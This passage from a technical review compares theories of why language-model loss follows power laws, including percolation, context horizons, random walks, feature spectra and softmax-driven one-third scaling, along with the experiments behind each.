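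Brill's 2025 paper had already used the cluster model to derive some expectations about features. Some features should identify an input's cluster or subcluster, and these should split as the autoencoder grows. Others should give the input's position within its cluster, which would require a combination of about four directions in the activations. Sparse autoencoders represent each feature as a single direction, so they would break these features up. These expectations loosely match what researchers have found in language models. One difference is that the best-known multidimensional features, for the days of the week and the months, are circles.

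Brill and Carlson have not yet checked whether sparse autoencoders trained on their networks show this splitting. Their probes establish only a correlation. To find out whether a network uses the latent variables, researchers would have to change its activations and observe the effect on its predictions. The current datasets contain only lists of numbers with numerical labels, not tokens or classes. Brill has also pointed out that many hierarchies are consistent with the same cluster, since the links can be added in any order. Brill has not yet generated these alternatives, which would let researchers change the hidden hierarchy while keeping the inputs the same.

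### Percolation as an account of sudden abilities

*A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024) uses percolation to model the progress of training instead of the distribution of the data, to try to explain why language models sometimes acquire an ability suddenly.

The data come from an artificial language with a grammar and a second set of rules about which words can go together, so that a man can walk but a telephone can't. The language has 900 entities and 18,000 properties, divided equally among 10 classes. A transformer learned to generate sentences, to put scrambled sentences back in order, and to build sentences around given words.

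The transformer learned in three phases. After about 100 training steps, its sentences were grammatical. At about 1,000 steps, it suddenly learned which subjects, verbs and objects fit together, and soon afterwards it became much better at the other two tasks. From about 10,000 steps, it improved steadily at matching entities with descriptive properties. Lubana and colleagues estimated that, at that point, memorising the pairs seen in training could give an accuracy of at most 20% on this matching. The transformer eventually reached 30–35%, so they concluded that it was inferring pairs it had not seen.

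Percolation can model when training data supports inferences about unseen pairs of entities and properties. Entities and properties are the sites of a network, and each pair seen in training is a link. If the training sentences mention a walking man, a walking lawyer and a stoic man, a chain of links leads from "lawyer" through "walking" and "man" to "stoic", which suggests that lawyers can be stoic too. When there are few links, the network consists of small clusters and few inferences are possible. Once a large cluster forms, most members of a class are connected.

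The threshold follows from the same argument as for the Bethe lattice. Let E be the number of entities, K the number of properties and q the probability that a given pair has appeared. Each entity is linked to about qK properties, and each property to about qE entities. The cluster keeps growing if q²EK is greater than 1, so the threshold is q = 1/√(EK), or √(EK) links in total. For one class, with 90 entities and 1,800 properties, the threshold is about 400 of the 162,000 possible pairs.

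If the number of different pairs seen grows in proportion to training time, the third phase should begin at a time proportional to √K. Lubana and colleagues varied the number of descriptive properties and found that the starting points coincided when they divided training time by √K. This supports the predicted scaling, but they did not predict the number of steps at which the third phase should begin.

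The theory did not hold for unscrambling sentences that contain descriptive properties, where the time at which the ability appeared grew as K^1.5. When Lubana and colleagues doubled the number of entities, this exponent rose to nearly 2, while the one for matching entities with properties stayed at 0.5. They suspect that unscrambling also depends on other mechanisms the transformer must learn, but they have no explanation for either unscrambling exponent.

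## Predicting the scaling exponents of language models

Brill's percolation model gives the same data exponent, 1/2, for every dataset near the percolation threshold. In 2026, Cagnetta and colleagues derived a formula that predicts the exponent for a particular text. The formula uses measurements of how quickly correlations between the text's tokens fade with distance and how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls as the context gets longer. The derivation starts from the idea that more data lets a network use longer contexts ("Next-token prediction on hierarchical data").

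### From correlations to a learning curve

Suppose "barked" occurs three tokens after "dog" more often than it would by chance. The covariance of this pair is the probability of finding both words at that distance, minus the product of their separate probabilities. Cagnetta and colleagues computed a table of covariances for all pairs of tokens at each distance. They measured the strength of the correlation by the table's largest singular value, which measures the size of its most prominent pattern. This strength falls with the distance n between tokens, roughly as n^(−b).

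As in the earlier test on Shakespeare's plays, sampling noise falls as 1/√P, so correlations at distance n become detectable at a threshold of about n^(2b) tokens. With P tokens, a network can therefore use correlations up to a horizon of

n* ≈ P^(1/(2b)).

The conditional entropy of the next token given the previous n tokens, Hₙ, falls towards a limit H∞ as the context grows, and the theory assumes that the excess over this limit falls as n^(−g). If a network makes perfect use of the context within its horizon and no use of anything beyond it, its loss equals the conditional entropy at the horizon. Substituting n* for n gives

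loss − H∞ ∝ P^(−g/(2b)).

With b = 0.88 and g = 0.325, doubling the horizon takes 3.4 times as much data and lowers the excess loss by 20%. Halving the excess loss takes more than 40 times as much data.

The formula also requires fast learning within the horizon, because real networks do not use their context perfectly. Knowing the nth token back lowers the entropy by an amount proportional to n^(−g−1). Suppose that, once P passes the threshold n^(2b), the fraction of this reduction that the network has yet to achieve shrinks as (n^(2b)/P)^δ. If δ is greater than g/(2b), the sum of these shortfalls over all distances up to the horizon falls as P^(−g/(2b)). Most of the sum then comes from tokens near the horizon, and the formula's exponent still holds. If δ is smaller, the sum falls only as P^(−δ), because the network is slow to learn to use even nearby tokens. The exponent then depends on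 the network as well as the text. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this slow learning in shallow networks, methods with fixed features, and models that count word sequences.

### Measuring the two exponents

Cagnetta and colleagues measured both exponents on TinyStories and WikiText, using a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens:

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation exponent b | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
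| Entropy exponent g | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Predicted data exponent g/(2b) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Exponent fitted to trained networks (first eight points, 95% interval) | 0.173–0.185 | 0.147–0.161 |

The researchers computed the correlations directly from counts. In TinyStories, the correlations follow a single power law over distances of up to 200 tokens, longer than most of the stories. In WikiText, the power law changes at about 32 tokens. The researchers fitted only the part below that distance, where the horizons in their experiments lie, and ignored a bump at about 10 tokens.

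Cagnetta and colleagues could not estimate the entropies by counting, because the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with their length. They instead trained language models on more and more data and recorded the loss at each context length, which is an upper bound on Hₙ. At short context lengths, the loss stopped falling as P grew, so they used it as an estimate of the entropy and fitted g to these estimates. They had 16 such context lengths for TinyStories but only three for WikiText.

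The prediction thus depends partly on trained networks. A network trained on the most data shows how the loss depends on context length, and the formula then predicts how the loss depends on the amount of data. But GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style transformers gave similar entropy curves, as did Mamba, which is not a transformer, and infini-gram, which relies on counting, so the decline in entropy is probably a property of the text.

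### Agreement with trained networks

To test the predictions, the researchers trained transformers from scratch on different amounts of text, usually with 8 to 20 passes over the same text. They tuned the training for each amount and checked whether larger models did better, so that only the amount of data limited performance. The fitted exponents in the table agree with the predictions. On TinyStories, the fitted exponent falls as the fit includes larger datasets. With all 12 points, its 95% interval is 0.149 to 0.175, which barely overlaps the predicted range. The theory does predict some flattening once the horizon approaches the length of the context window.

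A second test uses the learning curve at each context length. If the theory is right, all these curves should coincide once P is divided by n^(2b) and the loss is multiplied by n^g. They did on both datasets, and the match became visibly worse for values of b outside the measured range. The one exception was a LLaMA-style model on TinyStories, whose curves coincided best at b ≈ 0.65. With that value the formula would give an exponent of 0.25, but the model's overall learning curve was compatible with 0.185. Cagnetta and colleagues have no explanation for this.

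They also checked the assumption of fast learning, using context lengths of up to 12 tokens and at least ten times the threshold amount of data. In this regime, more data does not make longer contexts available, so any further improvement must come from better use of the existing context. For a GPT-2-style model on TinyStories, the remaining excess loss fell faster than P^(−0.185) at each of these lengths, as the theory requires.

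The largest horizon in these experiments was a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences. Leading language models have context windows of over 100,000 tokens and train on trillions of tokens. If the TinyStories power law continued, 10,000 times as much data would extend the horizon about 190-fold, to several thousand tokens. The change in the WikiText correlations at 32 tokens gives reason to doubt such extrapolations.

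There is evidence for one part of the mechanism at a larger scale. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens and recorded when it learned to predict each token in a validation set. They also found the shortest context that gave 90% of the full-context performance on each token. The model learned tokens that needed longer contexts later, and this trend continued beyond contexts of 256 tokens. It also learned rare tokens later than common ones, so context length is not the only factor. Because the experiment did not measure b or g, it does not test the formula.

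### Power laws from random walks

In the formula, the power law in the loss comes from power laws in the text. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) tests whether a transformer's loss can follow a power law without them. It uses an Erdős–Rényi graph, in which every pair of nodes is equally likely to be connected. The graph has 8,192 nodes and 53,292 edges, so each node has about 13 neighbours on average. A random walk on the graph moves from a node to one of its neighbours, each with equal probability. Treating each node as a token turns the walk into a text in which the next token depends only on the current one.

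This text has no power laws. All nodes are roughly equally common, and correlations fade exponentially with distance. Yet when Barkeshli and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on it for a single pass through the data, the excess loss fell as P^(−0.75). The mean squared error of this power-law fit was about 24 times smaller than that of the best exponential fit.

Some of this is unsurprising, because simple counting also produces a power law. Consider a learner that estimates the probability of each step by how often it has occurred. If a node has k neighbours and the walk has visited it V times, the expected excess loss there is about (k − 1)/(2V). Common nodes have more visits but also contribute more to the average loss, and the two effects cancel. The total excess for a graph with E edges and M nodes is

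(2E − M)/(2P),

or about 49,000/P for this graph. Counting therefore has an exponent of 1, whether or not the data contain power laws. What needs explaining is why the transformers had a different exponent.

The data alone do not guarantee a power law either. A learner that knew all neighbours are equally likely would need to see each edge only once. The probability that a given edge has not yet appeared is about e^(−P/53,292), so the learner's error would fall exponentially with P.

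On a graph with 1,000 nodes and 5,000 edges, the transformers' exponent was 0.68, and on one with 50,000 nodes and 2 million edges, it was 1.36 ± 0.24. On a graph where the number of neighbours follows a power law, it was 0.74, close to its value on the random graph of similar size. The size of the graph thus mattered more in these experiments than whether the number of neighbours followed a power law. The results also depended on careful tuning, which Barkeshli and colleagues found less necessary for natural text.

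They then gradually made the data more like language. The simplest dataset was a random walk in which the probability of each next token came from counts of neighbouring token pairs in FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. The next two were texts generated by one-layer and two-layer transformers trained on FineWeb-Edu. The last was FineWeb-Edu itself.

| Training data | Estimated entropy (nats per token) | Data exponent | Model-size exponent |
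|---|---|---|---|
| Token pairs | 5.40 | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 4.04 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 3.81 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Real text | 3.18 | 0.41 | 0.50 |

All these exponents come from two-layer transformers with a context of 50 tokens and a special way of scaling the weights and learning rates with network width. With standard scaling and a context of 100 tokens, the exponents on real text were 0.51 for data and 0.35 for model size. The data exponent stays near 0.5 throughout the series, even though the first dataset has no dependencies beyond neighbouring tokens. The model-size exponent falls as the data become more complex, but the drop from generated to real text appears only with standard scaling.

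The random walks do not contradict the theory of Cagnetta and colleagues. In a random walk, only the latest token helps to predict the next one, so a longer horizon brings no benefit, all the learning takes place within the horizon, and the formula g/(2b) does not apply. The walks show that a power law in the loss can arise without one in the data, but not that this happens with language. The results for real text are harder to reconcile with the theory, since exponents of 0.41 and 0.51 are about three times the 0.141 found for WikiText.

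### The irreducible loss

Much of the difference may come from the way the two groups fitted their curves. Suppose the loss is E + B/P^β, where E is the irreducible loss, the part that no amount of data removes. On a plot with logarithmic axes, the excess over E is a straight line with slope −β. The total loss is a curve, and its steepness at any point is

β × (loss − E)/loss.

If the excess is a third of the total loss, a straight line drawn through the total will give an exponent of about β/3.

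Barkeshli and colleagues used six Pythia language models to demonstrate the problem. Leaving out the irreducible loss nearly halved the exponent for model size and made the fit much worse. Michaud and colleagues had left it out when they derived the expected group sizes from their theory of quanta. Correcting this would raise their α from about 0.08 to about 0.15, which is still within the wide range that their measured group sizes allow.

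In the theory of Cagnetta and colleagues, the power law describes the excess of the loss over H∞, but in their tests they appear to have fitted the total loss. They obtained g by fitting a straight line to the loss at different context lengths, and the data exponent by fitting a straight line to the learning curve, apparently without subtracting H∞ from either. They also appear to have rescaled the separate learning curves without subtracting it. Only the check of fast learning includes a fitted limit.

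Leaving out H∞ reduces the apparent g and the apparent data exponent by the same factor wherever the two fits cover the same range of losses, and it does not affect b. The match between g/(2b) and the learning curve is therefore still good evidence that the loss follows the entropy at a growing horizon. But 0.185 and 0.141 are probably too low as exponents for the excess loss. The difference between them may also be partly an artefact, because if a larger share of a text's loss is irreducible, its line is flatter even when the true exponent is the same.

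A formula that Barkeshli and colleagues fitted to their results for real text with standard scaling gives an estimate of the size of the effect. For very large models, the formula gives a loss of 2.80 + 20,094/P^0.503, which is 4.70 at 10⁸ tokens and 3.40 at 10⁹. A straight line between these two points on logarithmic axes has an exponent of 0.14, although the exponent in the formula is 0.503. The 0.14 matches the WikiText value by coincidence, because the texts, vocabularies and training methods differ. Still, the calculation shows that the irreducible loss is large enough to account for the whole gap.

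Including an irreducible loss E makes the exponent β harder to estimate, because E can't be observed directly and has to be fitted together with β. A higher E goes with a higher β. Barkeshli and colleagues found that their exponents were sensitive to the range of data they fitted. When they refitted the results for the Chinchilla models separately for each model size, most data exponents lay between 0.3 and 0.6, with a mean of 0.41. Fitting a single formula to all sizes gave 0.37.

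The two groups may also have measured different exponents. With a window of 50 or 100 tokens, the horizon can reach the end of the window. The loss can then only approach the entropy for that window, at the faster rate δ that describes learning within the horizon. Fitting a separate limit for a fixed window would therefore give δ instead of g/(2b). Repeating the fits with increasingly long windows would test this explanation, since the exponent should fall towards g/(2b) if it is right.

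### Power-law spectra

An older explanation also traces the power law in the loss to one in the data, but it does not involve context. In *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022) examined the covariance matrices of CIFAR10 images and of WikiText tokens, each represented by the 768 numbers GPT-2 assigns to it. The eigenvalues (the variances along different directions), ranked from largest to smallest, fell roughly as i^(−(1+α)) with rank i from about the tenth onwards, with no gap between important directions and noise.

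A rough argument connects this power-law spectrum to a power-law loss, a result that Maloney and colleagues summarise as "power-law in, power-law out". A linear learner with P examples can determine its response along about P directions, starting with those of largest variance. Its remaining error is the total variance of the other directions. The sum of i^(−(1+α)) over all i above P is proportional to P^(−α), so the loss falls as P^(−α).

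CIFAR10 images have only 3,072 input values, so their spectrum ends there, yet larger networks continue to improve with more data. Maloney and colleagues found that randomly mapping the inputs to a larger number of features does not extend the power law if the map is linear, because it creates no new independent directions. Applying a ReLU after the map extends the power law to as many directions as there are features or examples, whichever is smaller. They built a data model with these properties from Gaussian latent variables with a power-law spectrum and solved it for a learner with fixed random features. The loss falls as a power law in both the number of examples and the number of features until one of them becomes the bottleneck, then plateaus. The loss also stops following the power law once either number exceeds the number of latent variables. Independent inputs with equal variances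 produce no scaling law.

This last result and the random-walk results come from different learners, which may be why they seem to conflict. The solvable model fits squared error with fixed features, so it describes lazy training, whereas transformers minimise cross-entropy and learn their features. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest, though they have not measured it, that power laws might develop in a transformer's internal activations even when the input has none. That would allow a spectral explanation after all.

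*Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) applies the idea of power-law data more directly to text. It studies a learner that predicts each token from the previous one, using fixed random features of limited width, when token frequencies follow Zipf's law. Its formulas closely matched results on WikiText2 and OpenWebText, but they describe how the loss depends on network width, so they cannot settle the disagreement about the data exponent.

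For language models, the spectral explanation has produced a weaker prediction than the theory of Cagnetta and colleagues. Maloney and colleagues showed that text has a suitable spectrum, but they did not use the spectrum's exponent to predict a transformer's learning curve. Such a prediction would also require knowing which features to use, because a transformer's features change as it learns.

### One exponent for every text

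*Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) proposes that the exponent comes from the model's softmax rather than from the data. The softmax is the last step of a language model, and it turns a score for each possible token into a probability proportional to the exponential of the score. To give one token nearly all the probability, the model must score it far above the others, and training widens this gap more and more slowly.

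They studied a student with a single softmax layer that learns from a teacher of the same kind. The student's weights soon point in the same directions as the teacher's, and then only their overall scale s has to grow. For most inputs, one token already has a clear lead and the error is negligible. Errors remain where the two leading scores are nearly equal, and the share of such inputs is proportional to 1/s. The loss is therefore proportional to 1/s, and its gradient to 1/s². Since s grows at a rate proportional to the gradient, s³ increases in proportion to the training time t. The loss then falls as

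t^(−1/3).

This holds as long as s is large but far below the teacher's scale. The details of the data affect only the constant in front, provided some inputs are ambiguous. If a model passes through its data once, with constant batch size and learning rate, the amount of data is proportional to the training time, so the data exponent is also 1/3.

Attention layers contain softmaxes too. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore, 2026) showed with small models that a softmax in any layer can cause the same slowdown. In the Pythia models, the scores in some attention heads grew as roughly t^(1/3) late in training, but those in the output layer did not. This suggests that attention is the bottleneck. It is more specific evidence than the loss curve because it shows where in the network the predicted growth occurs.

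Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the exponents of current language models are all fixed in this general way, while the data and the details of the architecture change only the coefficients. Their fits include an irreducible loss. When they left the time exponent free for four Pythia models, the fitted values were between 0.31 and 0.37. They also note that the two published data exponents for Chinchilla, 0.28 and 0.37, lie on either side of 1/3.

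Liu and Gore accept that values of 0.14 to 0.19 describe early training, when predictions are still fairly flat, and suggest that the exponent rises to 1/3 later. This explanation does not quite fit the experiments of Cagnetta and colleagues, who compared separately tuned models trained repeatedly on datasets of different sizes. Those models were limited by the amount of text rather than the number of training steps, so a mechanism that slows training over time does not directly explain their results. Part of the gap between the exponents may also disappear once both groups subtract an irreducible loss.

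The random walks support the claim that power-law scaling does not require a power law in the data, but their exponents differ from the predicted 1/3. This is not clear evidence against the prediction, because the derivation assumes sharply peaked probabilities, and a walk with 13 equally likely next steps does not have them.

The proposed explanations differ in what they predict for the data exponent of language models:

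| Explanation | What sets the exponent | Predicted value for text |
|---|---|---|
| Longer usable context (Cagnetta and colleagues) | decay of correlations and entropy | 0.185 for TinyStories, 0.141 for WikiText |
| Feature spectrum (Maloney and colleagues) | decay of the features' variances | none calculated for transformers |
| Softmax (Liu and colleagues) | slow growth of the scores | 1/3 for any text |
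| Percolation (Brill) | shape and sizes of clusters | 1/2 near the threshold |

Experiments by Wang and colleagues favour an explanation based on the data. The loss on an individual token usually dropped within a limited period, at about the same time in runs with different random seeds, and the smooth overall curve was the sum of these drops. Transformers trained on equal numbers of arithmetic problems at each of ten levels of difficulty learned the easy ones first, and their average loss fell almost linearly, not as a power law. But for natural text, Wang and colleagues obtained the learning times from the loss curves themselves, so the spread of these times accounts for the shape of the overall curve without explaining why it follows a power law or what sets the exponent.

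A more direct test would compare texts with clearly different values of g/(2b), using the same training method and fitting an irreducible loss each time. If the horizon sets the exponent, it should vary with the text, but if the softmax sets it, it should stay near 1/3. TinyStories and WikiText are too similar for this test, because their predicted exponents differ by only about 1.5 times the combined uncertainty.
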